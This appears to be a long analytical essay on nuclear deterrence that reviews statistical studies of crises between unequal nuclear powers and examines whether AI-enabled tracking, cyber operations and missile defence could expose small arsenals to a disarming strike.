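Japan meets Fuhrmann's conditions much better than Iran did. It can make weapons material on a large scale, accepts IAEA inspections, and few people think it is secretly racing for a bomb. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), written after both Iran wars had begun, Fuhrmann still names Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as the countries best placed to benefit from latency.

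Some Japanese officials see their nuclear industry as a deterrent. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, credited it with "very great defensive deterrent functions". Joe Biden, when he was vice president, told Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea. Biden was trying to compel China to act on Japan's behalf, but the warning did not stop North Korea's programme.

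All three countries are American allies, so their safety is poor evidence that latency deters attack. The safety of France and Britain is poor evidence for small arsenals for the same reason. Japan's alliance also makes its restraint easier to believe, because American protection reduces its need for its own bomb.

Japan's ability to build a bomb may help it more with the United States than with its enemies. Fuhrmann finds that American allies with enrichment or reprocessing plants and restrained programmes eventually host more American troops. He interprets this as an effort to reassure them so that they do not build bombs. But Japan's implied threat to build a bomb works only while Washington objects to it, and Trump has in the past spoken in favour of a Japanese bomb.

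## Statistical studies of crises between unequal nuclear powers

The crises over Cuba, Zhenbao and Kargil are famous partly because they were so dangerous, and their lessons may not hold in general. Some political scientists have therefore collected every crisis or threat that fits a fixed definition and tested whether states with more nuclear weapons tend to get their way. Matthew Kroenig found that the better-armed side wins more often, but Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found no such advantage, and Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin found that a very large lead is associated with failure. Fanlo and Sukin's result is probably the best statistical evidence that small arsenals protect weak states, but it rests on few crises and depends on how those crises came about.

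### What the crisis data record

Kroenig, Fanlo and Sukin all use the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, define a crisis as a situation in which a state's leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. The latest edition, the ICB Project's *Version 16*, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Very few of them were between nuclear states. Kroenig counted 20 from 1945 to 2001.

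Researchers get more observations by splitting each crisis into pairs of opponents. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union faced both the United States and Britain, which makes two pairs. Kroenig's 20 crises contain 26 pairs, and he counts each pair once from each side, for 52 observations. These provide much less information than 52 independent observations would, because allies in the same crisis usually win or lose together and the two sides' results are linked.

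ICB counts a state as winning a crisis if it achieves its basic goals. The other possible outcomes are compromise, stalemate and defeat, and Kroenig counts all three as failing to win. A crisis can end with both sides winning or with neither winning. Sukin's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) gives two examples. The United States won the Suez crisis of 1956 because it kept the Soviet Union from intervening in Egypt. Neither India nor Pakistan won the Kashmir crisis of 1990, which cooled after an American envoy urged restraint.

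Some of these judgements are debatable. ICB codes the 2001–02 confrontation as an Indian victory, although Pakistan did not meet most of India's demands. South Asian Voices' *The Start of a New Race for Nuclear Superiority?* notes that one could equally call it a defeat or a partial victory. The coding also mixes deterrence with compellence, since a state that only wants to be left alone wins if its opponent withdraws, while one that wants territory must gain it.

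### Kroenig's case for the larger arsenal

Like Powell, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in risk-taking. He adds that the state with more weapons expects to suffer less if the crisis ends in nuclear war, so it will run a higher risk before backing down.

In Powell's formula, this means that superiority lowers *D*, the loss from a nuclear disaster. In the earlier quarrel over an air raid, the stronger side would accept a risk of about 3 per cent and the weaker side about 4. If superiority halves the stronger side's *D* from 1,000 to 500, it would accept a risk of nearly 6 per cent and become the more determined side.

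Extra warheads have this effect only if they reduce the damage the opponent can do. If ten of a weak state's warheads are on launchers nobody can find, the stronger side will suffer about as much damage whether it has 5,000 warheads or 1,000. Kroenig's mechanism therefore works through *s*, the chance that warheads survive and arrive, and should be weak against a well-hidden arsenal.

Kroenig found that states with more nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to win nuclear crises. The result held when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into such crises. He also found some evidence that political stakes affect the outcome.

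Other researchers doubt this finding. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-analysed the data as 26 disputes and called the finding "extremely unrobust" because it disappeared under reasonable alternative models. This is plausible with so few cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one side clearly won 18 of the disputes and that the better-armed side won 13 of those. Coin tosses would give the better-armed side at least 13 wins about 5 per cent of the time. If historians reassigned two of those wins to the other side, the equivalent figure would be 24 per cent, and the pattern would be weak evidence.

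South Asian Voices extended the test to crises between India and Pakistan up to 2016. By its estimates, India had the larger arsenal until mid-2007 but won only two of the four crises in that period. India won, or at least claimed to win, the 2016 crisis, when Pakistan may have had the larger arsenal. But the two arsenals were nearly equal throughout, so a lead of a few warheads probably made little difference to either government.

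### Sechser and Fuhrmann on compellent threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann avoided mixing deterrence with compellence by studying only demands that another state change something, backed by a threat of military force. They collected 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001 for their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. A threat succeeded if the target complied before the challenger had to use force. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, reports the main comparisons:

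| What the challenger was trying to do | Success with nuclear weapons | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Compel any target by threatening force | 20% | 32% |
| Compel a target that had no nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |
| Win concessions in a territorial dispute | 35% | 36% |

The territorial figures come from a separate set of 348 disputes between 1919 and 1995. The 20 per cent success rate for nuclear states is based on ten successes out of 50, but three of the ten are the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France together made Serb forces pull heavy weapons back from Sarajevo. Counting that event once lowers the rate to about 17 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no link between having a larger arsenal than the target and success.

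They offer several reasons why nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. A nuclear strike cannot make a government hand over a terrorist or hold an election, and a state strong enough to have nuclear weapons usually has conventional forces that make a more believable threat. Using a nuclear weapon to gain something would also bring severe political and economic consequences. The target usually has more at stake, because it is defending the status quo.

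These reasons apply to small and large arsenals alike, and they fit North Korea's failure to turn its warheads into recognition or sanctions relief. They also make it harder to conclude that a weak state resisted a demand because of its arsenal. States without nuclear weapons defied nuclear-armed challengers 84 per cent of the time.

However, success rates can hide a state's power, because a stronger state may ask for more. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons asks for concessions worth 30 units and gets them a third of the time. With nuclear weapons, it asks for 60 units and still succeeds a third of the time. Its success rate is unchanged, but its average gain has doubled from 10 units to 20. A study that records only whether the target complied would not measure this increase.

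In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley objects that some results may also depend on arbitrary decisions, such as which state to call the challenger. He gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example. Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles, but Khrushchev had changed the situation first by sending them.

### Fanlo and Sukin test every threshold

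The simplest version of these tests counts any lead in warheads as superiority, whether it is one warhead or a thousand. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, thought this hid the most interesting cases. A state with fifty times as many weapons as its opponent almost certainly has the better force, but a state with 1.1 times as many may not.

There was no obvious ratio at which to call two arsenals unequal, so they tried every possible one. For each ratio, they excluded crises between states with closer arsenals and compared how often the stronger and weaker sides won the rest. They used ICB crises up to 2010 and controlled for differences in the two states' population, political system and military capabilities, among other things. They also recorded whether each state had a second-strike capability, which they defined as having missiles on submarines, mobile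 missiles or nuclear-armed aircraft constantly in the air.

| Ratio of the larger arsenal to the smaller | What happened in crises at or above this ratio |
|---|---|
| Just above 1 | The stronger side was significantly more likely to win |
| 2 | The stronger side had no advantage |
| 18 | The weaker side deterred the stronger in 82% of cases |
| 50 | The stronger side always failed |

Kroenig's result therefore reappears when the test includes all the crises, but the advantage of having more warheads comes from pairs of states with similar arsenals. In those pairs, it is hard to tell whether a slight lead decided the outcome.

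Fanlo and Sukin tested their finding on six versions of the data, which differed in how they treated France in 1961, whether they grouped allies together, whether they dropped crises with no visible nuclear threat, and how they judged disputed outcomes such as the Korean War. They also tried a statistical method better suited to small samples, and a stricter definition of superiority that required three times as many weapons and a second-strike capability. A large lead did not reliably help the stronger side in any of these tests.

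These results are good evidence against the claim that superiority wins crises, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages. Kroenig had only 26 pairs at all levels of inequality, and nine more years of data are unlikely to have added many, so the groups above 18 to 1 and 50 to 1 must be small. If the 82 per cent represents nine cases out of eleven, recoding one case would change it to 73 or 91 per cent. Even if the stronger side had a one-in-four chance of winning each crisis, it would lose five in a row about 24 per cent of the time.

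Whether "always" is accurate also depends on how one interprets the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969, when the Soviet Union had far more than fifty times as many warheads as China. Kroenig counts China's return to border talks as a Soviet success, which would mean the stronger side has won at least once. The Carnegie paper mentions another arguable exception, the Soviet Union against France in 1961, but France had no usable nuclear weapons at the time.

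Saying that the stronger side was "deterred" also assumes a cause. The data show that it did not achieve its goals, and fear of nuclear retaliation is only one possible reason. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear states failed to compel non-nuclear ones 84 per cent of the time, about as often as the stronger side failed in Fanlo and Sukin's crises above 18 to 1 (82 per cent). The two studies count different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the 82 per cent figure is not enough by itself to show that the weaker side's warheads made the difference.

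### Which weapons to count

These thresholds seem easy to apply to present-day rivals. By the estimates for the start of 2026, the United States has about 62 times as many warheads in its military stockpile as North Korea, and Russia has about 20 times as many as Britain and 15 times as many as France. The Carnegie paper put the American lead over China at almost eighteen to one in 2023, but on these estimates it is about six to one.

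A stockpile total is only one measure of the nuclear balance. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, argues that governments judge the balance by many characteristics of the forces, and often have wrong or incomplete information about the other side. He repeated two prominent statistical studies with new data and found that their results changed depending on how he measured the balance. He also found, through archival research and interviews, that American and Soviet leaders understood the balance inconsistently and subjectively during the Cold War.

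The Cuban missile crisis shows how much the choice of which weapons to count can matter. The Carnegie paper puts the Soviet arsenal in 1962 at about an eighth of the American one, which leaves the crisis below the threshold of 18. Kissinger's count of weapons that could strike the other side's homeland gives a ratio of about 30 to 1, which would put it above. The United States got its main demand, so on Kissinger's count Cuba becomes a prominent success for a vastly superior state, which would matter in a group of perhaps a dozen cases.

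China in the 1970s illustrates the misperception Logan describes, since American analysts rated its missiles more highly than China's leaders did. A dataset based on the true state of the Chinese force would have been a poor guide to American fears, while one based on American estimates would have been a poor guide to the confidence of China's leaders.

### Crises that never happen

Fanlo and Sukin attribute their result to the kind of disputes that become crises. A state with a far smaller arsenal risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so they expect it to give in to a stronger opponent's demand before a crisis starts, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. The weaker states that do enter crises are therefore unusually determined, and will let the risk of war rise until the stronger side, which has less at stake, gives up.

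A hypothetical example shows how this affects the statistics. Suppose very strong states make 100 demands of weak nuclear states, 80 over minor matters and 20 that threaten the weak government's survival. The weak states quietly accept 75 of the minor demands. The other 25 demands lead to crises. The strong states fail in 19 of the 20 crises over survival and in two of the five over minor matters.

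If 25 of 100 disputes became crises and the stronger side failed in 21 of them, the crisis data would show a failure rate of 84 per cent. That would greatly overstate the chance that a small arsenal defeats a demand if the stronger side got what it wanted in the other 79 disputes, including all 75 that never became crises.

If Fanlo and Sukin are right about selection, their figures support the claim that a small arsenal helps a state resist demands it considers fatal. The figures provide almost no evidence about demands to change a tariff or accept inspectors at one site, because a weak state that complied early would not appear in the data. This agrees with the evidence from India's strikes on Pakistan and with the broader argument about the balance of stakes.

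In an interview for LSE's *The downsides of being a nuclear superpower*, Sukin also describes a slightly different process, in which weak nuclear states have to look more determined than their forces would suggest "because they simply have no other choice". On this account, weakness itself produces resolve, or at least a show of it, and small arsenals might protect against a wider range of demands. Researchers cannot distinguish this process from selection using crisis outcomes alone, because weak states in crises would look stubborn under either explanation. They would also need a list of demands that strong states made or planned to make, including those the weaker side accepted without resistance.

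Nobody has such a list, and some scholars doubt that it would contain many quiet concessions to nuclear threats. Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024) that a state would expect a nuclear threat only over something very valuable, and that outsiders would easily notice if the state gave it up. They know of no examples. A target also has reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the target can usually still give in. Their argument is persuasive for explicit nuclear threats but less so for ordinary pressure from a superpower, which can make a weak state give way on small matters without mentioning nuclear weapons.

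### Which states have nuclear weapons in the first place

Selection also affects which states appear in the data as nuclear powers. The H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable notes that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which makes the effect of the weapons as hard to isolate as the effect of latency.

Earlier statistical work had found that two nuclear states were far less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states were. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level clashes but not more wars. Bell and Miller attributed the additional clashes mainly to nuclear states taking on wider interests, rather than to weak states using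 their new weapons as a shield for attacks on stronger neighbours.

Bell and Miller's result weakens the statistical case that nuclear weapons prevent war, and is a reason not to read too much into the absence of large wars between nuclear states. But it does not show that the weapons have no such effect. War is rare between almost any two countries, and few pairs of countries both have nuclear weapons, so even a strong deterrent effect might not be statistically significant.

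### Recent work

Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (*Security Studies*, June 2026) that most of this research has examined the wrong cases. They explain in the 2024 version of the paper that most crises in the datasets involve a nuclear state but no threat to use a nuclear weapon. By their definition, only 17 per cent of Kroenig's 52 observations involve a nuclear compellent threat, and only 12 per cent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 threats by nuclear states do.

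Downes and Glaser found ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to keep bombing Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. They count India's demands on Pakistan in 2001–02 as a failure, while ICB counts them as a success.

They also treat selection differently from Fanlo and Sukin. In a crisis that builds up gradually, both sides have chances to leave, so those that stay tend to be well matched in commitment and strength taken together. The size of their arsenals before the crisis then does little to predict who will win, and the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. When the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, a large nuclear advantage can change the target's decision because the target has not yet taken the weapons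 into account.

Downes and Glaser do not assume that a state with a smaller arsenal is more determined, so they offer weak nuclear states less reassurance than Fanlo and Sukin do. Their surprise cases are also relevant to any stronger state that suddenly reveals a new way to disarm an opponent that entered the crisis believing its warheads could survive.

Other recent papers are mostly sceptical of the value of nuclear superiority. In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Debs (2026) uses a formal model to show that greater nuclear capability clearly improves a state's security only in narrow circumstances. Capability that improves the state's first strike may win it better terms in peacetime, but with a higher risk of disaster.

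Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, argue that the statistical approach treats "singular events as interchangeable data points" and leaves out the personalities, misjudgements and accidents that decided each crisis. They direct this objection at people who think superiority wins, but it applies equally to the finding that a lead of fifty to one always fails.

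Without the percentages, very few direct tests remain. Of the ten threats that Downes and Glaser list, only the two Soviet threats against China in 1969 were made by a superpower against a state with a small arsenal and no nuclear ally. They count one as a failure and the other as a success, though China conceded only a return to talks.

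## Could advanced AI find and destroy a small arsenal?

The crises in these datasets took place when a determined government could usually keep some of its nuclear weapons hidden. A large lead in AI might make hiding them much harder. That would lower *s*, the chance in the model that warheads survive and reach their targets, and would probably affect states with few launchers first.

Specialists disagree about how far *s* would fall. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI will probably leave the threat of retaliation in place. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues the opposite in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and in a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Both arguments mainly concern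 Russia and China. Pimpale largely leaves out Britain, France, Pakistan and North Korea for lack of space, but says much the same tactics would work against them.

Lalwani lists three ways to remove a rival's second strike: destroy the weapons, stop the launch order from getting through, or intercept the missiles. Weapons at fixed sites are already vulnerable without AI. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* modelled an American nuclear strike on China's missile silos and estimated that no missiles in them would survive today. Even if China filled its new silos over the next decade, only two or three missiles would survive in the model. Weapons that move are harder for an attacker to find.

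### Finding launchers on land

The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy thinks AI trained on photographs from military parades could search this material for launchers. The software would only need to give an approximate location, because an attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. That area grows with the square of the distance the launcher could have driven since the last sighting. Halving the delay between sighting and strike therefore cuts the area by three-quarters, while doubling the launcher's speed quadruples it.

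Lalwani relies on Thomas MacDonald's research on whether radar satellites could follow mobile launchers. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and attacks on two model opponents, one equal to the attacker and one weaker. He found that tracking would require at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argues that earlier studies assumed launcher crews would operate badly, and that simple changes to the crews' routine are enough to keep the missiles safe today.

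The countermeasures Lalwani describes need little technology. Crews can move in short bursts, hide in tunnels or under bridges, hang netting over roads and build decoys. They can also move at night or under cloud, although this does not hide them from radar. In a crisis, the state could attack the satellites. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) had already found that such measures would leave both China and the United States unsure whether China's DF-31 missiles could survive.

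MacDonald's price of a few hundred billion dollars is less reassuring for a weak state than for China. It is well under half of what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. American investment in tracking mobile missiles is also aimed partly at North Korea, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), though the details are secret.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. In Winter-Levy's best case for the searcher, AI combines faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors, fleets of underwater drones and satellite images of wakes. He doubts this would work across an ocean, because it would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have low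 endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The submarine's owner could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) gives two main reasons. The first is that algorithms can extract only so much from noisy and deceptive data. The second is that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters, so the sensors will probably protect submarines before they threaten them. Russia and China keep their submarines in nearby seas, which they can guard with aircraft, ships and mines. American submarines rely instead on hiding in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

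Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion. Of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. An article from City St George's, a London university, expresses less confidence. It describes cheap uncrewed vessels that could search in large numbers and a technique that could turn undersea internet cables into microphones.

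Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and he writes that lasers of certain frequencies could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he accepts that satellites would give only brief sightings and that underwater drones would have to track the submarines. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI can make drones cheap and autonomous enough to do this.

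Submarines have become easier to find before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. Still, the episode shows that a superpower can be slow to fix a weakness in its most important weapons.

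### Command systems and missile defence

An attacker would not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither operation had to disable a nuclear command system, which is probably among a state's best-protected networks. An attacker would need lasting access to that system, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might take it as the start of an attack.

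In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) add that nuclear weapons are old, simple devices with no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. Pimpale also thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely. He expects AI to help an attacker confuse or delay the defender, which might be enough if missiles were only minutes away. But cutting communications achieves less against a state that has given its orders in advance, as Britain has done with its letters of last resort and North Korea claims to have done by law.

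Missile defence might then stop the last few missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* notes that the United States designed its 44 long-range interceptors for states such as North Korea, not for Russia or China. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If four were fired at each incoming missile and their failures were independent, the chance of stopping every missile would be about 92 per cent against two missiles but only about 63 per cent against eleven. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others too, so the real chances are lower. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might block North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable, and Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New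 Under the Golden Dome*, model how many would be needed against each adversary's missiles. Even a perfect system of this kind would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship or underwater drone.

### Pimpale's case for the attacker

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has been nearly impossible so far, but thinks the main obstacle is the cost of building enough satellites, drones and interceptors. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The side building missiles has the advantage, but that advantage would reverse if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

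Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that such savings are possible. Research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI could do much of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes to producing what they sell.

These figures do not by themselves support the tenfold saving Pimpale expects. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. That may be possible, because production includes engineers' time and expensive parts. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. But the interceptor in Pimpale's example becomes a hundred times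 cheaper, far more than the accounts can support.

Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rivals. The defender could dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly, but Pimpale thinks the attacker would find answers faster because its AI would do more of the research. He accepts that this acceleration has a limit, since people still have to carry out physical experiments.

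His forecast for software already looks too cautious. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Faster progress in software could bring a decisive lead sooner, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a country can build and launch thousands of satellites. Luisa Rodriguez recorded the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani in November 2025, so their forecasts also predate a year of rapid progress.

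Winter-Levy agrees that much depends on whether AI improves faster than other states adapt. He points out that rivals would see a huge new constellation of satellites, but might not notice if the United States suddenly got much better at analysing data it already had. Better analysis seems more dangerous for a weak state, because MacDonald's countermeasures work only if crews use them, and a government that believes its launchers are safe has little reason to disrupt their routine.

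### Why a small arsenal is an easier target

The cost argument matters less against a weak state, because a superpower can afford to spend far more per weapon than its opponent. If North Korea spent $1 million on each missile and the United States spent $10 million to stop each one, the United States would still use a much smaller share of its income, since its economy is about 900 times as large. High costs therefore give North Korea less protection from a disarming strike than they give Russia and China.

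The size of the arsenal also matters. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one of 50 survives falls from 99.5 to about 39 per cent, by the survival formula 1 − *fⁿ*. At the same 99 per cent, the chance of a survivor would still be 95 per cent for a force of 300 launchers, but only about 10 per cent for a force of ten. Improvements that would leave a large power's deterrent almost intact could therefore remove most of a small state's. But a single AI breakthrough that exposed every launcher would make even the larger force vulnerable.

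Pimpale thinks the easiest attack would be a surprise one in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons. North Korea and Pakistan probably store their warheads apart from their missiles, so an attacker that knew where the warheads were might not have to hunt for launchers. Neither country is known to keep missile submarines on patrol or to have early-warning satellites. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation, but a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in under 10.

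North Korea has roughly one-eightieth as much land as China to hide launchers in, and American aircraft can watch parts of it from the South or from offshore. North Korea's best protection may be its tunnels, because better image analysis cannot show what is inside a mountain, although an attacker could try to block the entrances. It also has many short-range launchers. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 250 that Kim Jong Un displayed in 2024, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one survived, though it might carry only a conventional warhead.

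Pakistan has more territory than North Korea, and its main opponent, India, does not lead in AI. Pakistan's position would worsen if the United States joined an attack or shared its tracking results with India. China might help Pakistan by warning it of an attack or telling it when satellites were overhead.

Britain and France have a different weakness. Their submarines are quiet and can use the open Atlantic, but each country guarantees only one at sea. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine on patrol, it would have the same chance of destroying a one-submarine force, but only a 0.4 per cent chance of destroying all eight submarines in a larger force. The attacker could also try to follow the single submarine from its home port. Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect submarines in port or on the surface nearby. The Australian Naval Institute's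 *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* notes that a submarine's missiles can also become unavailable if the submarine loses contact with its commanders. Sending out a second submarine in a crisis would help if the government had enough warning.

Stefanick studied only American, Russian and Chinese submarines, and a summary of Sanchez limits the reassuring result to fleets that are "currently survivable". British and French submarines probably meet that description today. North Korea could not assume that the result would apply to a new, noisy submarine of its own.

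Weak states could also use downloadable AI models to plan decoys and vary their launchers' movements. In late 2026 the best of these models were some months behind the leading public ones, and the top companies also had stronger models that they had not released. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may improve deception enough to offset better surveillance. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also expect new technology to help both sides, by making mobile weapons easier to track but also improving deception, communications and warning. A weak state can adopt some of these defences cheaply, but it has less room for mistakes than a state with hundreds of launchers.

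### How sure would a leader have to be?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for when a first strike looks worthwhile. Let *π* be the chance that the strike succeeds completely, *V* the value of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. If waiting is worth zero, the attacker is indifferent when

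*πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0*

The prize must therefore be worth at least

*V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

Suppose *D* is 1,000 units and *I* is zero. At a 90 per cent chance of complete success, the prize must be worth 111 units. At 99 per cent, 10 units are enough. Combining this with the survival formula for 50 launchers shows how quickly better tracking could weaken deterrence:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Prize needed to justify a strike |
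|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | About 193,000 |
| 99% | 61% | About 650 |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 51 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | About 5 |

At 90 per cent, practically no prize would justify the attack, but at 99.9 per cent, one worth a twentieth of the possible damage would nearly be enough. The formula treats one surviving launcher as a complete failure, an assumption that Winter-Levy says has long been disputed. Many academics think that even a few nuclear explosions would make victory meaningless, while American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This dispute matters more for a small arsenal, because a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of 50 launchers would leave only about five.

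A leader would also have to believe the estimate of *π*. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose a system reports a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is only 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then 89 per cent, and the prize needed rises from 10 units to 121. Even if the system reported complete certainty, the same doubt would keep the prize needed at 111, so raising the reported chance of success would hardly help until the president trusted the system.

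An attacker could not remove this doubt by rehearsing the whole attack. Hundreds of weapons would have to arrive almost together, and the opponent might have decoys or hidden launchers the attacker had never seen. Some parts of the plan are easier to test. For example, an intelligence agency could spend months checking whether its software predicted where known launchers would appear next. A small country would also have fewer places to hide unknown launchers. The argument that the plan can't be fully tested is therefore strong, but probably weaker for North Korea than for Russia.

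The formula also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. If leaders thought that leaving the other side's weapons alone carried an expected loss of 10 units, a 99 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify a strike, even if the attacker gained nothing else. Growing confidence in its AI would therefore make preventive war more tempting to an attacker.

As *π* approaches 100 per cent, the cost of the strike itself, *I*, becomes the main restraint. If *I* were 100 units instead of zero, the prize needed at 99 per cent would rise from 10 units back to 111. *I* includes the deaths the attack would cause, the anger of allies and the moral objection to starting a nuclear war. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. Pimpale expects more accurate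 missiles to lower *I*, since they could carry much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. An attacker that could destroy the launchers with conventional weapons would not need nuclear ones.

### Early launches and looser control

A weak state could respond by making retaliation faster or more automatic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) argues that states with little confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. It also describes how AI tracking could push them to strike first in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened governments to consider letting more people order a launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone stops them. Automation could also benefit the state that adopts it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) considers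 how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that better tracking cuts *s* from 50 to 10 per cent. If the state then lets local commanders fire when they lose contact with the capital, the chance of a launch, *r*, might rise from 20 to 80 per cent. The overall chance of retaliation, *s × r*, would fall only from 10 to 8 per cent. The state would have recovered most of its deterrent without protecting any more launchers, but a broken communications link could now start a nuclear war.

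Other ways to protect the weapons have similar drawbacks. Winter-Levy warns that launchers driven faster will crash more often, and that crews who stay off the radio to avoid detection are harder to control. A state without good sensors could try to launch at the first sign of an attack, but with only a few minutes to decide, it would have little chance of recognising a false alarm.

These dangers could begin well before any AI system can reliably find the weapons. Pimpale expects that as soon as governments believe their deterrent is at risk, they will shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning. A superpower could try to reassure a weak state by promising not to target its arsenal, but the weak state could not check what the superpower's software was searching for.

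## What an AI-dominant state could demand if some warheads survive

An attacker with much better tracking might destroy most of a small arsenal but miss a few launchers. It could still be AI-dominant, meaning that its lead in AI gives it military and economic capabilities no rival can match. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave them at its mercy. The question here is how much a state with subnuclear dominance could demand from a weak state that keeps some usable warheads.

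### Small demands and vital ones

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think surviving warheads would limit what an AI-dominant state could demand. Winter-Levy sees a limit on American pressure against Russia, and both expect it to hold even if AI widens the gap in wealth, as long as Russia can still retaliate. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy also points to North Korea, which the United States and South Korea have little ability to coerce on issues it cares about, despite their combined 1,000-fold economic advantage.

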